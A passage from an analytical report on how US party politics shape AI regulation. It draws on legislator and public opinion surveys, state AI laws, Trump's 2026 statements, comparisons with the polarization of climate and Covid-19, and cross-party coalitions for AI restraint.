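| Would support a data-privacy law | 70 | 61 | −9 |
| Government needs to regulate AI formally | 67 | 38 | −29 |
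| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28 | 31 | +3 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53 | 48 | −5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labor | 30 | 18 | −12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51 | 18 | −33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 | −36 |

The parties had similar views on whether AI is risky in general but were far apart on formal regulation, policing and weapons, where they already had opposing positions. Most of the Republicans who didn't want formal regulation still wanted some oversight, and only 8% of Republicans would have let companies regulate themselves. Republicans gave much more weight than Democrats to the views of private companies, but on ethical questions both parties ranked academics second among seven groups worth listening to.

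About 43 Democratic and 84 Republican legislators took part in the survey, so sampling error alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 points. The differences over police and weapons are probably real, but a gap of 5 or 9 points is compatible with either no difference between the parties or a true difference of 20 points or more. The response rate was about 2%, and legislators who already cared about AI may have been more likely to reply.

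### How a bias bill became a transparency law

The researchers also studied four sets of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, and Idaho's shows the triggers most clearly. Some courts use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In 2019 Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill that would have required proof that these tools were free of bias. In committee, supporters warned that the software could introduce racial bias. Another representative, Hartgen, denied that such bias existed. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defense lawyers, said the real unfairness was in the existing bail system, which the software might help replace.

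Chaney and his allies then began to talk less about race and more about secrecy. Companies treated the workings of their software as trade secrets, so nobody could know how much weight it gave to any factor. Jeff Clayton, who ran the American Bail Coalition, a trade group, told the committee that transparency was the most important part of the bill. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. That example interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it shifted the subject from crime to the state's use of computers to judge its citizens.

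The bill narrowly passed the committee. Legislators then removed the requirement to prove the tools unbiased, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the amended bill unanimously. The law opens all documents about the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

Clayton's members insure bail, and they lose business when courts release defendants without it. They therefore had a commercial reason to hinder the software's developers. Jacobson and colleagues conclude from this that an industry threatened by AI can bring Republicans to support regulation, and that it may have better lobbyists than the AI developers do. The supporters also gave up the requirement to show that the tools were fair.

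Two Colorado laws come closest to a controlled comparison. In 2021 the state passed a law on discrimination in insurance pricing that required companies to test their own systems and report the results, without enforcement. Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups testified in support, ten insurance associations opposed the bill or wanted major changes, and no academic testified. The vote followed party lines. A year later the state restricted facial recognition in policing and schools and paused new purchases. Six academics supported that bill, only two witnesses opposed it, and some of the most vocal critics of the insurance bill voted for it.

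The stricter bill won more Republican votes than the milder one, so strictness alone can't explain the division. But the bills also differed in the problem, the witnesses, the industry and the policy area. With so few cases, it is hard to say which of these four triggers mattered most.

In Illinois, bipartisan agreement on AI in hiring weakened within two years. Both parties supported a 2019 law that required companies to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. A 2021 amendment made some employers report the race of applicants and hires, and a small group of Republicans voted against it even though it had no enforcement provisions. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that such early agreement is often a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a notice rule because it implicitly approves the use of AI and could prevent tougher rules, while Democrats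 may accept it as a first step toward tougher rules. The mildest AI safety bills, which require plans and incident reports, could win votes from both parties for the same incompatible reasons.

The study covers only bills that became law. Partisanship may have killed others, so the study probably makes state politics look more cooperative than it was. In the Niskanen Center interview *Making AI policy* (2025), Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, describes his research on 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, including bills that failed. Democrats were more supportive of bills that protected consumers or equal opportunity, for example by stopping an algorithm from rejecting job applicants because of their names. He found no clear party pattern on the other bills, many of which were meant to attract investment. His results, which come from a much larger set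 of bills, fit the idea that the definition of the problem matters.

### Similar fears, different remedies

Local officials in both parties also share worries about AI but disagree about what government should do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials from counties, cities and townships, with 524 respondents in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most questions about AI's likely effects but disagreed more about policy. In 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans thought government should regulate AI.

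Few of these officials could have learned a party line on AI by then, so they were probably applying their general view of government to it. This is how a new issue would start to become part of an old conflict.

By 2023, support for regulation had risen to 84% among Democratic officials and 68% among Republican officials, narrowing the partisan gap from 32 points to 16. Republican support rose 25 points in one year, even though the party usually resists regulation. A sudden change in the technology can evidently outweigh party habit for a time, at least when no Republican President is arguing against regulation.

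Parties outside the United States also differ mainly in how they interpret AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress. They used a language model to find and classify 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. In a sample of 538 speeches, the model's judgment of relevance matched a human coder's about 98% of the time.

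Party families differed only modestly in how often they discussed AI and work, but far more in how they described it. Radical-left parties called AI a threat to work in about nine in ten of their speeches with a clear view. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties called it an opportunity in roughly 80 to 86% of theirs. A speech could count as both, and about a third of the speeches from these last four families also mentioned a threat.

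The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical right parties. Chueri and Törnberg think these parties prefer to talk about national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. Populist conservatives in the United States distrust large technology companies and favor limits on them. If they made AI's threat to jobs a central cause, they would differ from most radical right parties abroad.

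Being in government also appears to matter. Governing parties spoke more favorably of AI than opposition parties did, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year. The party-in-power account would predict this difference, but a comparison between parties in and out of power can't establish that entering government makes a party more favorable to AI.

### The President's signals

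Republican voters received their plainest cue on AI in September 2026. On Saturday the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Trump answered on Monday with six social media posts, according to News' *I am the hoax buster* (2026). He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax, "even wilder" than the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia or the "Global Warming Scam". NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy* quotes a post in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that he also accused Democrats of promoting fears about AI and described concern over data centers as part of the same campaign.

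In Jacobson and colleagues' terms, Trump was redefining the problem. Republicans had no agreed position on the danger, and he presented it as part of a political fight they already knew. The comparison with climate change is especially useful for this because a Republican who accepts it doesn't need a separate opinion about AI.

However, the signal was less consistent than the posts suggest. Speaking by phone to a technology conference the same day, Trump repeated that the whole thing was a hoax but added that "we have to be a little bit careful", according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*. Some of the leading advocates of caution were also hard to portray as Democrats. Musk, for example, had spent about $300 million to help elect Trump in 2024, according to Saunders.

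Vice President JD Vance gave a different reason to resist regulation, telling reporters that AI companies' requests for it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a 'hoax'*. A populist conservative who dislikes the companies could oppose a safety law on those grounds. Conservatives also had a competing cue from Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large following in the MAGA movement, who was due to join Sanders the next day at an event calling for "pro-human" AI.

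Trump held this position for the rest of the month. On 21 September he again dismissed the idea of robots attacking people, and Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) describes him as promising to speed up AI. Days later he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

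On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord under which the companies would adopt internal controls and use outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, like the framework in June's executive order.

The accord may still matter as a cue to Republican voters. Outside auditors are useful only if something could go wrong, so by signing the accord Trump conceded part of what he had denied in his posts. A Republican who took both the accord and the posts seriously would accept outside checks on AI companies but oppose a law that required them. If Republican voters draw that lesson, polls about worry or safety testing might hardly change, but the effect would appear in answers to questions about binding federal rules.

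### Does the timing fit?

If leaders' cues changed opinion about AI, the change should come after the cues. *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2026) has unusually detailed data for checking this. Every day since 18 April 2024, Jones, a sociologist, has asked 11 American adults how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", collecting 8,551 responses by the end of May 2026. Republicans' average support passed Democrats' in December 2024 and stayed higher afterward.

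The crossing came in December 2024, a month after the election and a month before Trump took office, so it can't have been a response to anything the new administration did or said in office. Vance's speech at a summit in Paris, where he said he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, came later, in February 2025. The timing fits the party-in-power account better, since Republicans knew by December that their side would soon run the government. Jones suggests this explanation, but also that the growing commercial use of AI may have appealed to Republicans, or that Musk's association with it may have worried Democrats. The timing doesn't rule out the leaders-first account, because statements during the election campaign could also have served as cues.

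The date is uncertain. The sample of eleven people a day comes to about 330 a month across all parties, all from an online panel whose members are paid to take surveys. Pew's figures show Republican concern falling by 4 points between 2023 and 2024, while Joe Biden was President. If that fall was real, the change of President can't have caused it.

Public support for AI fell even under a pro-AI President. On Jones's scale from −3 to +3, average support rose until about April 2025 and then fell by nearly one point a year. When respondents explained their answers in their own words, the odds that they mentioned water or electricity rose more than sixfold each year. This suggests some people were reacting to AI's use of these resources, which may matter to them whatever their party leaders say.

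Jones's published results end before the September posts, so the closest available comparison is between YouGov's July poll and the AP-NORC poll taken two weeks after the posts. The share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast was 2 points lower in the AP-NORC poll, and the share of Democrats was 8 points higher. Differences in pollster and wording could explain both changes.

If the figures are roughly right, Democrats became more worried about AI over a summer of alarming news about it, while Republicans' level of worry hardly changed. Trump's cue may have had no effect, or it may have kept Republicans from becoming more worried too. To distinguish between these explanations, a pollster would have to interview the same people before and after a cue, or show Trump's posts to a random half of a sample.

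In mid-October, about four weeks after the posts, a small majority of Republicans still told ABC News and its partners that the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. But four weeks is a short time in which to look for a shift, since the sorting that Abramowitz and Saunders studied took decades.

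## Whether AI is following the path of climate policy

Opinion on AI in 2026 looks much like opinion on climate change around 2000, when the parties had begun to diverge but voters within each party still disagreed. Within ten years climate was among the most partisan issues in the country, and many advocates of AI restraint fear that AI will follow the same path. Whether they are right depends on what divided the parties over climate and how much of it applies to AI.

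### How climate change became partisan

Environmental laws used to pass with large majorities in both parties. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, recounts that no senator voted against the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, and only one House member withheld support. In 1990 Congress extended the act to acid rain and the ozone layer, with 89 votes in the Senate and a 401–25 vote in the House. Mitch McConnell, later the Senate Republican leader, voted for that bill, and Jim Inhofe, then a Republican congressman from Oklahoma, cosponsored it. In 2015 Inhofe, by then chairman of the Senate environment committee, threw a snowball on the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming.

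Most Americans first heard of global warming in the summer of 1988. Through the 1990s, members of Congress divided by party on environmental votes, but their voters mostly did not. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) reports that liberals and conservatives gave similar answers when pollsters asked how much they worried about the environment, but differed more on policy. Public opinion on AI now follows much the same pattern, with liberals and conservatives similarly worried but further apart on policy.

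The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set mandatory limits on greenhouse gas emissions, brought the first signs of a wider split. Democrats had doubts about it too, and before the final negotiations the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. Jon Krosnick and colleagues polled the public before and after the debate in autumn 1997 and found that overall opinion hardly changed, but a partisan divide began to appear.

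Gallup has long asked whether the effects of global warming have already begun, and the table shows the percentage in each party who said yes. The figures for 1998 and 2008 come from Guber, those for the other years up to 2010 from McCright and Dunlap's *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011), and the latest from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

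| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 47 | 46 | +1 |
| 2001 | 49 | 60 | −11 |
| 2003 | 42 | 60 | −18 |
| 2006 | 45 | 70 | −25 |
| 2008 | 41 | 76 | −35 |
| 2010 | 29 | 70 | −41 |
| 2026 | 28 | 82 | −54 |

Until 2008, the gap widened mostly because the Democratic figure rose 30 points in ten years, while the Republican figure fell 6. A gap can therefore grow very large with little loss of Republican support. Over the next two years, the Republican figure fell another 12 points.

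During those years, Congress considered a cap-and-trade bill that would have limited national emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it 219–212 in June 2009, with eight Republicans in favor, and Senate leaders gave up on it in July 2010 without a vote. McCright and Dunlap describe skepticism about climate change as a litmus test for Republican candidates in the 2010 election. But a deep recession had also drawn attention away from environmental worries, and belief fell among Democrats too, so the bill can't explain the whole drop.

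The parties have since moved further apart on nearly every climate question. In 2001, 52% of Republicans told Gallup that human pollution was the main cause of warming. In 2026, 28% did, compared with 90% of Democrats. The share of Republicans who worry "a great deal" about warming has fallen to 6%, the lowest Gallup has recorded. The gap between the parties on that measure grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017, according to the Breakthrough Institute. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) reports that Pew found a 54-point gap on whether humans are the cause of warming.

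Survey questions about policy give the closest comparison between climate change and AI restraint. In Pew's 2026 survey, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that this gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade Pew has asked the question. When ABC News asked in October whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was not. The gap is 30 points smaller on AI. About three-quarters of that difference comes from Republicans, who are much more willing to support government action on AI than on climate change, while Democrats answered similarly on both issues.

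### What drove the parties apart

McCright and Dunlap emphasize organized opposition most. After the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, conservative foundations, think tanks and politicians set out, with money from oil and coal companies, to discredit claims about global environmental problems. They promoted a few scientists who rejected the mainstream view. American reporters, used to presenting two sides of a story, gave these scientists far more attention than their standing in the field justified. When Republicans won Congress in 1994, the movement gained allies who could challenge climate science from inside the government.

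Voters who said they understood global warming best were the furthest apart on it, as expected if they were picking up these messages. In ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010, 83% of liberals who said they understood global warming very well believed it had begun, compared with 64% of other liberals. Among conservatives, 36% of those who said they understood it very well believed it had begun, compared with 46% of the rest. Guber's 2013 study also found that people sorted by party only as they became familiar with the issue and with their leaders' positions. Public education about AI could therefore widen the gap if each party's supporters get their information from their own side.

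Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more of the blame on Democratic leaders. They compared climate skepticism in nearly 200 polls with news coverage from the same years, which they analyzed with software. Skepticism, including among Republicans, moved with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. On this account, Republicans grew more skeptical partly because they kept hearing about climate change from politicians they disliked. To test whether the cues caused the change, the researchers also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. By then most people knew which party cared about climate, so a Democratic cue could have a larger or smaller effect on an issue not yet tied to a party.

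Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different risks for AI restraint. If funded opposition caused most of the party division over climate policy, the main risk is a similar campaign by companies and ideological groups. If prominent Democrats set off a backlash, supporters of AI restraint could cause another by making Democrats their most visible advocates.

Other research also suggests that leaders strongly influence public opinion. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives reject a scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news had no effect on their doubts about evolution. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of climate speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, argues that party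 leaders' words matter a great deal, borrowing the phrase "the elite partisan battle over the issue" from a 2012 study of concern about climate change by Robert Brulle and colleagues. Opinions about AI probably resemble those about climate more than those about evolution, because few people have a religious or family tradition that shapes their view of AI.

The remedies mattered as well. McCright and Dunlap point out that a binding treaty threatened things conservatives value, such as free markets and national sovereignty. Some Republicans may have doubted global warming because they disliked the proposed remedies. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this idea in 2014 and called it "solution aversion". In their experiments, Republicans were more willing to accept a statement about warming when it came with a free-market remedy than with government regulation.

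### Testing the analogy

The argument by analogy is that AI restraint will become a Democratic cause, as climate policy did, because the two issues share the same features. In both cases, scientists warned of a danger that most people couldn't see for themselves, a wealthy industry faced regulation because of the warning, and the remedies required government. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier made a similar forecast in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Could Drive 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025). They expected Republicans to cast doubt on AI regulation and Democrats to stress consumer protection, as each party had done with earlier technologies.

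In 1970, scientists were warning about air pollution, rich industries faced regulation, and the remedy required government, yet Congress passed the Clean Air Act almost unanimously. Those three features can't be enough by themselves to divide the parties.

The parties were less polarized in 1970. Guber describes conservative Southern Democrats and moderate Northeastern Republicans who often voted with the other party, most of whom were gone by the 1990s. Because the two parties now disagree about nearly everything, the climate analogy works better as a claim about what happens to a new issue when the parties are already polarized. In that version, AI today is comparable to climate in 2009, not 1970.

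Researchers agree far less about whether advanced AI will escape human control than climate scientists did about warming by 2007, when the United Nations' climate panel called it "unequivocal". A politician can therefore dismiss the danger of AI without rejecting a scientific consensus, which makes it easier to oppose restraint. However, some leaders of AI companies, including Amodei and Altman, have called for a slowdown, whereas oil and coal companies in the 1990s helped pay for attacks on the evidence of climate change.

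AI companies disagree about regulation, and AI money has backed both sides in elections. Optimists mention this difference from climate policy most often, but it is less reassuring than they think, because the fossil-fuel industry also split. After Kyoto, many fossil-fuel companies, though not ExxonMobil, stopped attacking the science and began to advertise their environmental credentials. This angered conservative activists, who kept attacking it. In the decade after the split, the partisan gap over climate grew from 11 points to 41. Vance's suspicion that AI companies' requests for regulation hide a "Trojan horse" suggests that a company's support could even make some Republicans more hostile to a bill.

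Mild AI rules, such as those on safety tests, would fall on a handful of companies and cost most voters very little, whereas a cap on emissions would have raised energy prices for everyone and hurt coal-mining states most. A pause raises a larger concern, which is losing ground to China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. The Senate objected to Kyoto in 1997 on similar grounds, since a limit that binds only Americans can appear to help their competitors. An international treaty to slow AI would come closest to repeating the climate fight.

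Many of AI's harms are also more personal than a slow rise in temperature. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, according to the Los Angeles Times. Tech Brew (2025) links growing alarm over suicides and "AI psychosis" to a federal inquiry into chatbot companions, and reports that Senate Republicans had opened their own child-safety investigation. Such harms give conservatives reasons to support limits on AI regardless of what Democrats say.

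Local harm hasn't kept other environmental issues from dividing the parties, though. Smog affected Republicans and Democrats alike, and in the 1970s they largely agreed about it. In Gallup's March 2026 survey, at least half of Democrats worried a great deal about each environmental problem listed, including the environmental impact of AI data centers. Among Republicans, the highest figure was 38%, for polluted drinking water, according to UPI (2026). On data centers, AI has in effect become part of the climate dispute, which may be why the topic produces some of the widest partisan gaps in AI polling. In NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, Senator Alan Armstrong, an Oklahoma Republican, complained that some Democrats put climate concerns ahead of "winning the AI race".

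NOTUS found a clear party divide among members of Congress, but no Republican its reporter talked to wanted zero regulation. By contrast, in 2015 and 2016 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, counted 182 members of Congress who denied or questioned human-caused warming, all of them Republicans. Climate policy once had prominent Republican supporters too. John McCain, the party's 2008 presidential nominee, ran on a cap-and-trade plan, but by 2010 supporting one could end a Republican's career. The Republicans who now favor AI limits show that the party hasn't settled its position, but their support doesn't guarantee that the party will end up favoring limits.

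### The pace of division

The partisan gap in concern about AI has shifted faster than the gap on climate did. In Pew's polling, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats by 13 points in 2023, and Democrats were more concerned by 7 points in 2026, a swing of almost 7 points a year. Gallup's climate gap moved 42 points between 1998 and 2010, or 3.5 points a year. The shift also came earlier in AI's life as a public issue. Democrats became the party more worried about AI less than four years after ChatGPT's release, whereas the parties were still level on climate ten years after the summer of 1988. If the AI gap kept widening at its recent rate, it would reach climate's 2010 level in about five years.

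A straight line through four years of polling is weak evidence that AI will follow the path of climate policy, and the speed of the swing makes the two issues look more alike than they are. Republicans began as the more worried party on AI, so about two-thirds of the swing only brought the two parties level. The gap was larger in 2023, when Republicans were more worried, than in 2026, when Democrats were. The questions also differ, since Gallup asked whether something was true about the climate and Pew asked how people felt about AI. However, early Republican concern didn't prevent a later decline on climate, where almost half of Republicans in 1998 thought warming had begun.

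The change since 2025, when the two parties were about equally worried about AI, concerns advocates more. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), most of that change came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. In the climate data, too, people with strong ideological commitments moved apart most clearly.

Opinion on regulation may also be dividing by party. In the April 2025 survey that the Cobb County Courier covered, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation, a 12-point gap. ABC News found a gap twice as large in October 2026, though its question was somewhat different. The political scientists who ran the 2025 survey concluded that party had no significant effect once they controlled for traits including ideology. Controlling for ideology may hide part of the party division, because most liberals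 are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans.

If the party gap on AI mostly reflects who is in office, a change of President could still reverse it. The change from George W. Bush to Barack Obama did not reverse the gap on climate, which widened under Bush and kept widening in Obama's first two years.

Covid-19 divided the parties much faster than climate did. On 25 March 2020 the Senate passed a relief bill of about $2 trillion, 96–0. On 3 April Trump announced his own health officials' advice to wear masks and said he wouldn't wear one. Two weeks later he called on social media for the liberation of three states whose Democratic governors had imposed lockdowns. By summer, whether people wore masks gave some indication of how they voted. People in counties with Republican majorities were also spending more time away from home.

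The restrictions reached everyone at once, and people had to choose in public whether to comply. Limits on AI developers would not force a comparable choice on most voters. Using AI also doesn't mark a person's politics. In Gallup workforce data from early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work, but *The Politics of AI* finds that the difference is no longer significant after controlling for education, and that it reverses after also controlling for occupation and industry. A sudden wave of layoffs or a ban on a popular chatbot would directly affect far more people, and might divide them much faster.

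The pandemic also showed the limits of a leader's influence. Trump's administration had paid for the rapid development of vaccines, yet Republicans became less likely than Democrats to take them. When Trump recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed. If Republicans come to see AI limits as a Democratic cause, a Republican president who later wants such limits may be unable to change their minds.

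Climate and Covid-19 are too few cases to estimate the probability that AI will also divide the parties, especially since people chose them because they turned out badly. People rarely compare AI to the ozone layer, though the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect it, by 83–0 in 1988. Climate and Covid-19 do show that early agreement between the parties doesn't guarantee that an issue will stay bipartisan. But AI differs from each of them in many ways at once, so we can't tell from these cases which differences will matter.

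### Should AI restraint have a party?

Some AI safety advocates conclude from the history of climate activism that their movement shouldn't take up other causes. They think climate activists joined so many other campaigns that skeptical Republicans came to see climate action as part of a package they didn't want. These advocates accept that licensing, limits on computing power and treaties are political, and they want to fight for them. But they object when well-known safety advocates also publish opinions on immigration, housing or the Middle East, because doing so drives away listeners who disagree and gains nothing on AI.

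Advocates in this camp would recruit champions and spokespeople from both parties and give each its own reasons for concern. Some would stay neutral toward researchers on algorithmic bias, a field many people associate with the left. They also want standard safety tests and a shared database of incidents, so politicians start from the same facts. A few would shift most of their effort to Republicans, who hold the presidency until 2029.

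Merkley and Stecula's findings support the advice about messengers, since a Republican messenger can't provoke the same backlash against the other party. The claim about side causes has much less evidence behind it. The main studies of climate opinion measured industry opposition, news coverage and party cues, but not whether activists talked about other issues. Cap-and-trade also became a partisan cause despite its strong Republican pedigree. George H. W. Bush signed the 1990 law that used tradable permits to cut acid rain, yet the parties split over the same basic method in 2009. Self-discipline may help AI safety advocates, but opponents can make an issue partisan even when advocates make no mistakes.

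Democratic strategists draw nearly the opposite lesson, that an issue needs a party to champion it. All five interviewed by Winsor (2026) in *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* wanted Democrats to be more aggressive. One of them, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Bernie Sanders, called trust on AI "a true jump ball" between the parties. A poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the impact of large technology companies, social media and AI. The article also reports that 86% of voters said it was important for the next Congress to set stricter safety standards for the industry. The strategists blame timid leaders and the industry's money for their party's hesitation. They also worry that a Republican such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri will claim the issue before the 2028 election.

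Their advice is better suited to winning elections than to passing a federal law before 2029. A candidate gains when an issue separates the parties, but a bill facing a filibuster or a veto needs votes from both. The strategists have a point about champions, since Democrats passed the country's largest climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes, which decades of appeals to both parties had not achieved. But Insurance Journal reports that Trump's second administration has quickly reversed policies from the Biden years and earlier, so a law that depends on one party may last only as long as that party holds power.

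Advocates may have less choice in this than either camp assumes, because from January a federal AI bill will usually need a Democratic committee chair's support to advance. Supporters can still look for a Republican to cosponsor the bill and explain it to Republican voters before anyone else does.

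## Who joins the coalitions for AI restraint, and why

Supporters of AI restraint already have some Republican allies. In March 2026, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, the general counsel of the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Steve Bannon all endorsed the same declaration on AI. They formed a *cross-party coalition*, in which groups from opposed political camps act together on one question, often for different reasons.

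A bipartisan majority can form without a coalition. Ninety-nine senators voted to strip the moratorium on state AI enforcement in July 2025, and a senator could cast that vote without working with anyone in the other party. Members of a coalition work together on an issue, but unlike members of a movement, they don't need to share an identity or expect to stay together through many disputes. Bannon and the teachers' union can be in the same coalition on AI and oppose each other on everything else.

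A *blocking coalition* only has to agree on stopping a proposal, so its members can object for incompatible reasons. Passing a law takes an *enacting coalition*, which has to agree on the text and have enough votes.

### Why opponents cooperate

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from a day without legal competitors. The Baptists supplied the public argument, and the two groups never had to meet. Idaho's bail industry was a bootlegger in this sense when it supported limits on the courts' risk software.

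Vance's suspicion of a "Trojan horse" amounts to a charge that AI companies support AI safety laws out of self-interest, because large companies can afford to follow rules that might ruin smaller rivals. But self-interest and principle are often hard to separate. An actor who wants control over digital copies of her voice is protecting her income, and she may also think it wrong to copy a person without asking.

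The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in the 1990s that judges with different moral theories can often agree on how to decide a case. He called this an *incompletely theorized agreement*, meaning agreement on a result without agreement on the reasons. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI researchers, some of whom worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and others about more powerful future systems. They proposed that the two groups work together on selected policies while keeping their different views. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they also argued that such collaboration had been key to the policy success of earlier expert communities.

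Groups that agree on a restraint for different reasons can stop agreeing when a new question depends on those reasons. For example, two groups may both want to protect children from chatbots, but a law has to define harm to a child, and their definitions may be opposite.

The Advocacy Coalition Framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith began developing in the 1980s, predicts which alliances last. It distinguishes people's deep values, such as how far to trust government, from their *policy core beliefs*, which apply those values to one area of policy. Whether companies or elected officials should decide how fast AI advances is a policy core question. People compromise more easily on details, such as the revenue threshold in a reporting law. Groups that share policy core beliefs tend to stay allied for a decade or more, while groups that share only a short-term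 goal tend to separate once they have won or lost.

By this standard, members of the coalition for AI restraint have a fair amount in common. Most think AI companies have too much power and shouldn't write their own rules. They disagree about who should have that power instead, and many on each side would not trust the other side's officials with it.

Humans First, a campaign group that began as a project of the Center for AI Safety, tried to bring the left and the right into one organization. In March 2026 it held a town hall in a Manhattan church. The three organizers who spoke had backgrounds on the left, according to Spitfire News. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room* podcast, sat at the back. A month later the group relaunched as an organization of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organize the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021.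 She told the Washington Examiner that the left and the right "operate in completely different ways" (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026).

The split fits Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's prediction, but it ended only a shared organization, not all cooperation. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that in July, people with anti-Trump signs came to data center protests that the now conservative group had organized. Separate groups can attend the same protest without agreeing on a name, a leader or a vocabulary.

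### What each group wants

Populist conservatives distrust both the technology and the people who own it. In remarks collected in *Excerpts on AI*, Bannon conceded at the National Conservatism Conference that AI "could have tremendous upsides" but warned of a downside that nobody understands. Kremer says she supports restraint because chatbots manipulate children and because the technology billionaires who removed Trump from their platforms now want to develop dangerous AI without limits. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the President to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. Mandatory approval of this kind would be a form of licensing.

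Josh Hawley is the Senate's most active member of this group. He has introduced bills with Democrats to ban companion chatbots for minors, let people sue AI developers under product-liability law, and make companies report layoffs caused by AI. In June he and Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat, wrote a letter demanding that data centers disclose their energy use. *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*, which the consultancy Penta Group wrote to advise companies, calls such pairings "coalitions of convenience" that could break up when the discussion moves from disclosure to enforcement.

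Populist conservatives may have less influence than their prominence suggests. A source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in Humans First had access to the White House. Some Trump allies also suspect that liberal donors are behind the group, because Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for some of its early work. Kremer says her organization has taken none of his money. Leicht's *AI & Jobs* identifies a broader obstacle: a Republican turn against AI would alienate the technology investors who are now part of Trump's coalition.

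Conservative family and faith groups are closer to the populists than to business Republicans, but their argument is about human purpose. According to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace human beings and their families. He wants AI that serves families and workers, and has urged conservatives to learn from unions' long experience with new machinery. Johnnie Moore, who leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, supports rapidly developing AI tools that cure diseases but opposes autonomous machines smarter than people.

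Unions mainly want a say in how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, published an AI policy program in October 2025 that stresses collective bargaining and limits on the use of software to monitor and discipline workers. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, have campaigned for state laws requiring a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, seeks allies to put more pressure on lawmakers. She told Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, that her union could put only limited pressure on them over child safety, but that religious organizations, other unions and some conservatives could together make them nervous.

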